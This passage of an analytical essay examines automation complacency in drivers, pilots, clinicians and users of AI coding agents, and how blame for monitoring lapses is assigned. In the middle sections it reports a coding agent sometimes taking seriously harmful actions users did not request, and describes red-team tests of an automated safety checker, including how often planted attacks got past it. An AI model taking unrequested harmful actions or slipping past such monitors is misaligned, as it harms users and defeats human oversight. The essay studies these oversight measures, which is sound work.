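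It is harder to tell whether the drivers watched the road less. Around first-level reminders, the share of time they spent looking down or over their shoulder rose by nine percentage points over the month, as did the share spent on activities unrelated to driving. But the share spent looking at the car's central display fell by eight points, perhaps because they no longer needed to study an unfamiliar screen, so the time they spent looking at the road must have stayed almost the same. The researchers also analysed only the alerts and the ten seconds before and after them, so attention to the road over whole trips could have risen or fallen.

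The reminders were a crude test of attention. In about half of the first-level alerts, the driver already had a hand on the wheel. The message appeared on the central display, and drivers looked at the road 77% of the time before an alert but 56% of the time during it. Lockouts, the harshest sanction, look more promising because they fell from nine in the first week to one in the last, although a single driver accounted for 12 of the 16.

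Takeover records give a more favourable picture of drivers' monitoring. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected data from 364 drivers and examined 6,206 takeovers during lane keeping or car following. When drivers braked or steered, they began before the automation disengaged in 65.6% of cases. Many of them were evidently watching closely enough to act without waiting for the system to disengage. But braking can itself switch the system off, which makes this order more likely, and a dataset of takeovers leaves out the hazards that drivers failed to notice.

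Wang and Zhou also looked at 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the one ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5% of them, the shortest time to collision (how long the cars would take to collide at their current speeds) was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Some drivers may have been slow to see the danger. Others may have reacted promptly and had to wait for the brakes to take effect, since time to collision in braking cases reached its lowest point, on average, only 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

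### The last five seconds in San Antonio

On 24 February 2024 a Ford using BlueCruise, a hands-free partial automation system, hit a stationary Honda on a highway in San Antonio, Texas, at about 75 mph. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) includes a record of where the person in charge was looking, which the *Royal Majesty* investigators lacked. In the last five seconds before the crash, the driver glanced at the road three times, for a total of one second, and spent the other four looking at the central screen. The car travelled about 167 metres in those five seconds.

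The car's monitoring system rated him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. It was designed to alert a driver who looked away for five continuous seconds, and even his shortest glance at the road, 0.2 seconds, restarted the count. It had alerted him twice in the previous 30 seconds, and the NTSB calculated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of those seconds.

None of his glances in those five seconds lasted more than two seconds, the limit that US guidelines for in-car devices recommend for a single glance away. But together they probably broke the standard set by Euro NCAP, a European car safety rating programme. It gives top ratings only to cars that can detect repeated short glances adding up to ten seconds of looking away in any thirty, and the count restarts only after the driver has watched the road for a full two seconds.

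Euro NCAP's rule is close to what Moray asked for, since it sets how much looking is enough regardless of whether anything is in the way, although nobody derived it as an optimum. But it is hard to see what a driver could gain from a navigation screen that would justify watching the road for only one second in five at that speed, at night. So little watching is much better evidence of complacency than the collision itself. The woman driving ahead of the Ford saw the Honda only just in time to change lanes.

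In a second BlueCruise crash, in Philadelphia a week later, the monitoring system instead recorded the driver as looking through the windscreen for all five seconds before impact, yet she did not react to two stopped cars. A photograph showed her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators seated a test driver in the same position, and when he looked at a phone held there, the system recorded him as looking at the road. She was also impaired and driving at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, so inattention was only part of the explanation.

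The two crashes killed three drivers of the stationary cars, while both Ford drivers had minor injuries. A driver who considers only the danger to herself will therefore look away more than one who also considers the danger to others, and neither a model of the driver's own goals nor a study of her habits can correct for that difference.

### Medical advice from AI

Doctors who use diagnostic AI can check its advice against the patient's records and scans, but a thorough check may mean repeating the whole diagnosis. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI advice, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while advice from a model the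 researchers had deliberately biased lowered it by 11.3 points.

One piece of bad advice thus did about four times as much harm as a good one did good. If a fifth of cases came with biased advice, the gains and losses would roughly cancel out, and below that share the clinicians would do better with the AI than without it. A hospital could reasonably adopt such a system knowing it would cause some errors the doctors would not have made alone. Those errors would often harm different patients from the ones who benefited.

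The researchers also showed some clinicians images marking the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. The images did little to protect these clinicians, and the biased model still lowered their accuracy by 9.1 points. We cannot tell from accuracy alone whether they skipped the evidence or examined it and found the advice persuasive. A rule requiring doctors to look at the X-ray would help only if they had been skipping it. The Berlin students, for instance, opened every reading and still followed the wrong diagnosis. The clinicians were also judging written cases with no patient at risk, so they may have checked less than they would on a ward.

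### Approving an agent's actions

A coding agent is an AI system that writes programs, runs commands and changes files for a user. The AI company Anthropic reports that users of its agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Until August 2026, Claude Code's usual default was to ask permission before acting, so users saw a steady stream of prompts.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the prompts asking for permission to act. The company thinks that many people click without reading. The approval rate alone cannot show this, because if 99% of the proposed actions are harmless, a user who approves 97% is refusing some harmless ones. Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, so they do not approve everything. They may sensibly save their scrutiny for plans, when changing direction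 takes little work. But people also reject plans because they have changed their minds, so a rejection does not always mean that they found a mistake.

Researchers can measure what users miss only if they know which actions were dangerous. Anthropic had a research firm give 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replace one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when testers had already seen at least 50 prompts. An automated checker, which the company was preparing to use instead of the prompts, blocked 89% of the same commands.

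This experiment has the same gap as the flight simulation with gauges. It counts missed failures but does not record whether people read the approval prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a ruined file, so skipping the prompts may have been the efficient way to finish the job. The decline within sessions looks like learned reliance, but fifty harmless prompts are weak evidence that later ones are safe. By the rule of three, as many as one in 17 could still be dangerous. The company also had a commercial interest in showing that its checker was better than its customers.

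Even so, the gap is too large to explain away, and the testers tended to miss the same commands as the checker. Of the 116 commands that the checker let through, the testers caught six. If they had been as likely to catch these as any others, they would have caught about 16. Adding a person to the checker would therefore have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Mosier's second pilots similarly showed that a second monitor adds little when it misses the same things as the first.

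The autopilot manual for the *Royal Majesty* had proposed automating supervision as the next step, and Anthropic did roughly this when it made the checker the default for most individual and team subscribers. If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the program goes back to asking the user for approval. The user then has to judge the agent's actions when it is having the most trouble, perhaps after hours of not watching it, which is similar to the arrangement Bainbridge described.

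The checker frees users' attention, and the company reports that business customers who use it submit about 25% more code changes. That would be a benefit if the changes were equally good and the checker caused the increase. But customers chose whether to use it, and the keenest users may already have been the most productive.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the coding agent Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

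Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. The new strategy could well be better supervision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent takes 100 actions and one is harmful. A user who approves every action, and recognises a harmful one 5% of the time, has a 5% chance of stopping it. A user who reads only ten actions picked at random, but closely enough to recognise a harmful one 70% of the time, has a 7% chance. If she can guess where trouble will arise, so that her ten include the harmful action 60% of the time, her chance rises to 42%.

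Stepping in after an agent has acted works only if the damage can be undone. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API are irreversible. The agent also helps by stopping to ask questions. It does this more often than users interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But an agent that is wrong without being uncertain will not ask, so the user gets no warning, as when an alarm fails to sound.

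The interruption figures are weaker evidence of vigilance than they seem. Someone who approves each action can correct the agent at the next prompt and has less need to interrupt. Interruptions would therefore rise when approvals stopped, even if nobody watched more closely. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which could lead to more interruptions. Only about a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded from the same figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

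Better evidence would come from the errors that nobody interrupted. Researchers could have independent reviewers check a random sample of finished work for serious mistakes, and compare new and experienced users on tasks of equal difficulty. If more mistakes remained in the experienced users' work, and they interrupted faulty turns no more often than sound ones, they would simply be watching less. Planting errors in sessions that run without approvals would be a quicker test.

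Anthropic has published one comparison of real harm. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the automated checker. This is encouraging for the checker, but the comparison excludes sessions that were never flagged. If the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other, the percentages will differ even when the harm per session is the same.

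### Errors that look right

An AI system's mistake can be harder to spot than an out-of-range reading on a cockpit gauge, because faulty code or a wrong diagnosis may look correct in every obvious respect. The testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they were shown, so subtler errors would presumably get past people more easily.

Software is relatively easy to check, because programmers can run the code and test it. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort, and sometimes as much expertise as doing the work. If this leads a user to check rarely, she will have little evidence of how reliable the system is, even if many of its answers seemed satisfactory.

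A user's experience with an AI assistant may mislead her if it comes mostly from routine tasks. Suppose the assistant is right on 95% of routine requests and 60% of difficult ones, and 90% of her requests are routine. Its overall accuracy is then 91.5%. If she trusts every answer to that degree, she will trust answers to routine requests slightly too little and answers to difficult ones far too much.

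### When the machine changes

The *Royal Majesty*'s officers had three and a half years of experience with the same receiver, but a software update can change a car or an AI system overnight. After the first update to the Volvos, a researcher noticed that the steering assistance stayed on in tunnels and past exits where it used to cut out. A driver who had learned to expect it to cut out there would have been wrong, though harmlessly. Reagan and colleagues could not observe such a driver because each group drove only one version.

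An update that improves a system overall can also introduce new failures. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Anthropic's automated checker by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then strengthened the checker, and Apollo retested it on attacks the checker's developers had not seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

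That is a clear improvement. But if the old version had missed 12% of these attacks, its rate across all of Apollo's tests, it would have stopped nearly a quarter of the attacks that got past the new version. A user who had learned from experience which dangers she could leave to the checker would be relying on it in those cases.

She could protect herself by checking more closely for a while after each update, as she would with an unfamiliar machine. Whether people do this is unclear. Anthropic found that Claude Code's longest turns grew smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, with no jumps when new models came out. If users had become markedly more cautious with each new model, these turns might have shortened for a time. But the figure describes only the longest turn in a thousand, and turn length also depends on how fast the model works and how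 hard its tasks are.

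## Complacency as a verdict on operators

Researchers can leave open how much monitoring would have been enough, but after a fatal accident investigators have to state a cause, and prosecutors have to decide whether to charge the person whose job was to monitor. In *The danger of losing situation awareness*, Dekker (2015) held researchers partly responsible for the consequences, because others can turn researchers' terms "against the very people on whose side our field was born".

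### Dekker's moral argument

The argument rests on four premises:

1. Calling an operator complacent implies that she did not try hard enough.
2. Accusers infer this lack of effort from the bad outcome, with the benefit of hindsight.
3. Investigators and courts adopt the inference because research seems to support it.
4. The people who designed and managed the system then escape scrutiny.

Dekker describes complacency as one kind of "deficient motivation" that accusers attribute to people whose understanding of events turned out to be wrong. This fairly describes how people ordinarily use the word. A juror who hears it will probably think of smugness or laziness, although Parasuraman and Manzey's definition mentions only how often a person monitors.

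Dekker writes that accusers who speak of lost situation awareness are only comparing "what you knew then versus what I know now". Anyone who knows how an accident ended can find something the operator missed. Still, a bad outcome is some evidence of carelessness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one operator in ten is careless, and that careless operators miss 90% of failures while careful ones miss 30%. If 100 operators each face one failure, nine careless and 27 careful ones will miss it. A miss therefore raises the chance that an operator is careless from 10% to 25%. An employer might reasonably look into the work of an operator who missed a failure, but she is still three times as likely to be careful as careless, so a court that convicted operators on a miss alone would usually be wrong.

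Dekker's evidence about courts mostly concerns situation awareness. He cites a criminal case in which the prosecution said that an operator had "lost situation awareness" and was therefore criminally negligent in causing two deaths, and an inquest at which the coroner used a similar phrase about an American jet crew that had bombed British soldiers in Afghanistan. He also imagines a lawyer questioning a doctor whose patient has died. The doctor agrees that good care requires accurate situation awareness, and the lawyer stops after the doctor admits not knowing that a combination of drugs had caused the patient problems 18 years earlier in another state. Dekker gives only one real example for complacency, an accident at Lexington, Kentucky.

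Dekker calls de Winter's proposal to treat such constructs as merely operational "a run for moral cover". He argues that people with "legal battles to win" will use the terms as if they named a real defect, whatever researchers intend, and that researchers cannot disclaim responsibility for this.

Dekker is right that a definition in a journal does not bind a prosecutor, but a strict definition is useful to the defence. A lawyer can ask how often her client should have looked, who set that figure, and how often he did look. Dekker doubts that anyone who champions constructs such as complacency could defend an accused operator. He cites Moray and Inagaki's paper as proof that complacency is "nonsense", but the paper would make a good defence because Moray and Inagaki take the definition seriously and require accusers to show that monitoring fell below an optimum.

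### The wrong runway at Lexington

Before dawn on 27 August 2006, a controller at Lexington cleared Comair flight 5191 to take off from runway 22. The captain instead turned onto runway 26, which was unlit and 3,501 feet long, and the first officer began the take-off. According to the figures in *Bombardier CL-600-2B19*, a US Federal Aviation Administration case study, the jet needed 3,744 feet to reach the speed for lifting its nose. The crash killed 49 of the 50 people aboard, and only the first officer survived.

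Dekker writes that NTSB investigators combined complacency and situation awareness "in all their circularity" to explain this accident. The official findings only partly support him. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* gives the probable cause as the pilots' failure to use the available cues and confirm that they were on the right runway. The Board also listed their chatting during the taxi, "which resulted in a loss of positional awareness". But the word "complacency" appears in neither the probable cause nor the 28 findings. In *Flight Crew Performance*, the staff presentation on the pilots, Byrne (2007) pointed instead to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what fits a belief and discount what does not, and called the pilots' performance uncharacteristic.

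At the Board's public meeting, one member, Kathryn Higgins, said, "I think this accident was all about complacency," according to AIN's *Crew confusion contributed to Kentucky takeoff accident* (2007). *Questions remain on Comair jet crash*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the hearing gave a picture of the pilots as "distracted, disoriented and complacent", but that investigators could only speculate about why two skilled pilots had made such basic mistakes. Dekker's complaint fits this meeting well, because people were using "complacency" in place of an explanation that nobody had found.

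The voice recorder provides separate evidence that the pilots were chatting, so the finding about positional awareness is not circular. But it is a weak explanation, because the conversation ended 37 seconds before the aircraft stopped at the wrong runway, and the pilots then waited there for about 50 seconds with the runway's sign in view.

The Board also had evidence besides the outcome. Two other crews had used the same signs and markings to find runway 22 in the previous few minutes. The pilots had set their heading marker to 227 degrees, but the aircraft was pointing to 266. During the take-off the first officer remarked that it was "weird with no lights", and the captain agreed. The darkness had an innocent explanation, because the first officer had landed at Lexington on an earlier night when some of the lights on runway 22 were out. Two successful crews are also a small comparison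 group. The FAA's review found at least 80 cases of aircraft using or lining up on the wrong runway between 1981 and 2006, and Lexington had three of the five layout features common to the worst airports.

These pilots had no automation to supervise, so the laboratory research on complacency has little bearing on them. It applies better to the controller, who cleared the flight for take-off and turned to paperwork because he did not expect a crew to have trouble finding the runway. The Board's staff wanted to list his inattention as a contributing factor, but AIN reports that the members left it out in a split vote. One member, Deborah Hersman, wrote that her colleagues should have added nine factors, which Claims Journal (2007) says included the controller's fatigue, a short-staffed tower and outdated airport charts.

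The majority's shorter list gives Dekker's fourth premise some support. But the Board did name the FAA's failure to require a separate clearance for each runway crossing, and the FAA later changed that rule.

The legal consequences fell mainly on the airline. Comair settled with most of the families, and in 2009 a federal jury awarded $7.1 million to the family of one passenger. An employer generally has to pay for its employees' negligence, so a finding that the pilots were careless makes an airline liable. A manufacturer, an airport or a regulator has more to gain when the blame goes to the crew.

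### Two accounts of the Amsterdam crash

On 25 February 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 crashed just short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine people died, including all three pilots. The Dutch Safety Board asked Dekker to study the crew's actions. In his *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, Dekker (2009) traced the accident to a faulty radio altimeter, an instrument that measures height above the ground. At about 2,000 feet, the left altimeter showed a height slightly below zero. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, used this reading and cut the thrust to idle, as it would just before touchdown. Meanwhile the autopilot kept following the normal path down to the runway.

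For about 70 seconds, the pilots wanted idle thrust. Controllers had brought them in above the normal path, so they had to descend and slow down at the same time. The cockpit display read "RETARD", as it does in an ordinary descent. The speed then fell below the one selected for landing, and nobody noticed for about 30 seconds while the crew completed the landing checklist. By the time a stall warning shook the controls, it was too late to recover.

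Boeing's training and manuals did not tell pilots that the autothrottle always used the left altimeter, even with the right autopilot flying. The captain had almost 11,000 hours on the 737, but he had probably not learned this from either experience or training. Dekker also stresses that the crew had to notice something that did not happen, since the only sign of trouble at first was that the aircraft did not stop slowing down.

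The Dutch Safety Board (2010) likewise attributed the loss of thrust to the altimeter. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the final report, the Board also faulted the pilots, mainly for neglecting or dismissing signs that they should abandon the approach. FlightGlobal's *Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 stalled as faulty altimeter triggered thrust cut* adds that the aircraft was not in a stable approach at 1,000 feet. Dekker, who finished his study ten months earlier, had concluded that what the crew could see suggested they could still land. Both accounts may be right, since continuing the approach could break a rule and still be understandable given what the crew saw.

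Dekker concludes that the pilots believed they had protected the aircraft from the faulty altimeter by using the right autopilot. This is doubtful, because his own timeline shows that they also tried to engage the left autopilot little more than a minute before the thrust was cut. The airline trained its pilots to use both autopilots on such approaches (AeroSafety World, 2010), so the crew were probably following their training rather than isolating a fault.

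Dekker's method also has a weakness. He writes that if investigators cannot understand why a crew acted as they did, it is "because we have taken the wrong perspective". An investigator who follows this rule will always conclude that the crew acted sensibly, just as one who reasons back from the crash will always conclude that they were complacent.

The handling of Dekker's study supports his argument better than anything in it. The Dutch board published the study only a decade later, one day after a New York Times investigation. *A Decade Later, Dutch Officials Publish a Study Critical of Boeing*, the newspaper's follow-up, reports that the board's original report had excluded or played down the study's key findings. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *2009 airliner crash probe only told half story*, this followed objections from an American team that included Boeing representatives. Boeing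 does seem to have escaped some scrutiny, but nobody needed the word "complacency" for that to happen. Its advice to pilots after the crash, as Dekker paraphrases it, was to mistrust the machine, "stare harder at it" and intervene earlier. Such advice leaves operators to catch a design's failures without calling anyone complacent.

### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded her earlier positions with each switch, so it could not predict her path. It registered an imminent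 collision 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back from braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay in case of a false alarm, and relied on the operator while it lasted.

The operator had been streaming video on her phone for the whole trip. She looked down for five of the last six seconds and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the collision.

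Dekker's second premise fails in this case. A camera inside the car showed that the operator had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. That was far too long, and an investigator could have said so even if nobody had crossed the road that night.

The NTSB called the operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", but the evidence for complacency is weaker than the evidence that she was distracted. She was streaming from the start of the trip, so the car's good performance on that trip cannot have led her to stop watching the road. If reliance on the automation was the reason, it must have developed on earlier shifts, and the NTSB does not compare her first weeks in the job with her last. The Board also now uses the term more freely. It cites its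 own report on the *Royal Majesty* as evidence of automation complacency, although in that report it had blamed "overreliance".

But the NTSB's findings on complacency were mainly criticisms of Uber. Five months before the crash, the company had stopped putting a second operator in each car. It had cameras to check whether operators were watching the road, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking system, which might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The NTSB found that Uber "did not adequately recognize the risk of automation complacency" and had no effective countermeasures.

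This finding counts heavily against Dekker's fourth premise. Uber could have described the phone use as one employee's misconduct that no company could have foreseen. Research showing that people generally monitor reliable machines poorly undermines that defence, because an employer should plan for a lapse it can expect.

The Board still named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause and listed Uber's failings only as contributing factors. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, objects that this singles her out despite the Board's own findings. Blaming her for failing at a task is somewhat at odds with stating that humans are "very poor" at it. But people who cannot stay alert for hours can usually refrain from watching a video, so the Board had reason to treat her phone use as more than an ordinary lapse of attention.

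The courts distinguished more sharply between the operator and the company. Uber settled with the victim's family within two weeks, and in 2019 a county attorney found no basis for criminally charging the company. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation. Prosecutors can charge an operator without relying on research on complacency, and the NTSB's reasoning does not seem to have determined this result. The Board says that it does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its accident reports in civil suits for damages.

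The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's metaphor, when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had little control over the system's behaviour, and this protects the system and its makers. Her examples include the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crew of Air France flight 447.

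The metaphor fits the legal outcome in Tempe, where only the operator was convicted. It fits her conduct less well, because although she could not have known how the software classified pedestrians, she had a clear view of the road and a brake pedal. The Amsterdam pilots are a better example, since they were answerable for an autothrottle and nobody had explained to them how it worked.

### Describing a lapse without blaming anyone

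Parasuraman and Manzey regarded complacency as a drawback of certain system designs and warned against treating it as just another kind of human error, which was their answer to the charge that they were blaming operators. A hospital can record that nurses make more dosing mistakes at the end of a double shift, and change the rota, without accusing any nurse of carelessness. Similarly, an engineer who knows that people will check a reliable machine less can allow for this in the design.

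This answers the claim that the concept must imply bad motives, but not Dekker's point about what listeners will hear. "Complacency" is a poor word because of how listeners will hear it. Some people who mean no harm by it still make it sound like a personal affliction. Transport Topics, for example, reported from the Tempe hearing that the operator was "suffering from" what an NTSB engineer called automation complacency.

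"Insufficient monitoring of reliable automation" is a clumsy substitute for "complacency", but it covers most of what researchers need. "Reduced monitoring" leaves out the standard, since a person who checks a machine less than she used to may now be checking it exactly as often as she should. "Insufficient monitoring" includes the standard but not the reason she looked too seldom, which matters because fatigue, a badly placed display and long experience of a dependable machine need different remedies. If the NTSB had written that Uber failed to recognise the risk of operators monitoring reliable automation too little, its criticism would have been just as strong.

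In its earlier Lexington findings, the Board explained the controller's conduct without using the word "complacency". It wrote that he missed the error because he "did not anticipate any problems" with the taxi and gave more attention to his radar duties. Readers can see what he did and why, and decide separately whether to blame him.

However, a new term such as "insufficient monitoring" will not protect operators for long, because people who want to blame them will find a way to do it with that term too. "Loss of situation awareness" sounds technical and morally neutral, but according to Dekker prosecutors now use it to allege criminal negligence. He also notes that it appeared in 85% of the reports Australian investigators produced in 1996.

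*Broken components versus broken systems* (2015), a reply to Dekker, proposes a different change, arguing that whole systems lose situation awareness and individual people do not. This fits the Amsterdam crash, in which the aircraft had a second altimeter that the autothrottle did not use. Complacency can also be attributed to systems. Aerossurance suggests that an organisation, like a person, can fail to perceive a risk or tolerate too much of it. Uber's supervisors seldom looked at the recordings they had of their operators, which comes close to Parasuraman and Manzey's definition of complacency if the operators count as part of the system being monitored. Even if complacency is attributed to an organisation, a prosecutor still has to decide whether to charge a particular person.

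### Suboptimal, unreasonable and culpable

People who call an operator complacent may be making any of three judgments. Her monitoring was suboptimal if a different rate of checking would have reduced overall losses. She was unreasonable if she checked less than a sensible person with her information and duties would have. She is culpable if others can fairly blame her, which also depends on whether she could have done better and what excuses she had.

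The Lexington controller's case shows that monitoring can be suboptimal without being clearly unreasonable or blameworthy. The NTSB found that his paperwork could have waited. Watching the take-off would have disrupted his work very little and might have saved 49 lives, so his monitoring was almost certainly suboptimal. It is harder to call him unreasonable, because crews rarely line up on the wrong runway and the FAA's policies did not encourage controllers to watch for it. Blaming him is harder still, because he was probably tired and was alone in a tower that should have had two controllers under FAA guidance.

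The Amsterdam crew's monitoring was probably suboptimal as well. So close to the ground, no checklist justifies going thirty seconds without checking the airspeed, although one of the pilots may have looked at it without taking it in. Whether the crew were unreasonable depends on the action being judged. They had good reason to expect idle thrust for the first 70 seconds, but less reason to continue an approach that did not meet the usual conditions for landing.

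In Tempe all three judgments go against the operator. Uber's rules prohibited phone use, her training had covered pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks, and nothing except the phone kept her from looking up. None of this makes Uber less culpable, because two parties can each be fully to blame for the same death. Dekker's fourth premise treats blame as a fixed amount, so that blaming the operator more means blaming the company less. This is a mistake in ethics, but it is often true in law, because where a court divides damages by percentage of fault, a manufacturer pays less as the operator's share rises.

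A person can also be at fault when her monitoring was good enough. An inspector who skips a pointless check and signs a form to confirm she did it has lied, even if skipping the check was the best use of her time.

Luck affects culpability in a way it does not affect the other two judgments. Under Arizona law, endangerment means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, whether or not anyone is hurt. That describes the Tempe operator's conduct better than homicide does, since she was as careless in the 26.5 seconds when nothing happened as in the five seconds before the crash. Yet prosecutors would not have heard of her if the road had stayed empty. Other test drivers may have watched their phones just as much without hitting anyone.

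### The EU's duty of human oversight

European law will soon require both the providers of high-risk AI systems and the organisations that use them to guard against over-reliance. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of these systems, which include some used in recruitment and medical devices. Providers must supply them in a form that allows overseers to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. Organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

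These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products other EU safety laws already cover.

The Act treats over-reliance as something to expect of ordinary people, and it gives the duty to address it to providers and employers, who can do the most about it. This follows Parasuraman and Manzey more closely than critics of complacency might have feared. However, awareness is a weak remedy. In a study by Mosier and colleagues, professional pilots who were briefed about automation bias made as many errors as those who were not. A provider might satisfy the letter of Article 14 with a warning in the manual and a short training course. An employer could later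 cite both as proof that the overseer knew the danger and ignored it, which would make her easier to blame than if nobody had warned her.

Regulators could reduce this risk by asking providers for evidence that overseers catch errors in practice. A provider could plant known mistakes in realistic work, as Anthropic did with its coding agent, and report how many the overseers found in the time their employers normally allow. If trained people working under normal conditions caught only one mistake in seven, a regulator would have good reason to reject the design before anyone had to decide whether a particular overseer was complacent.
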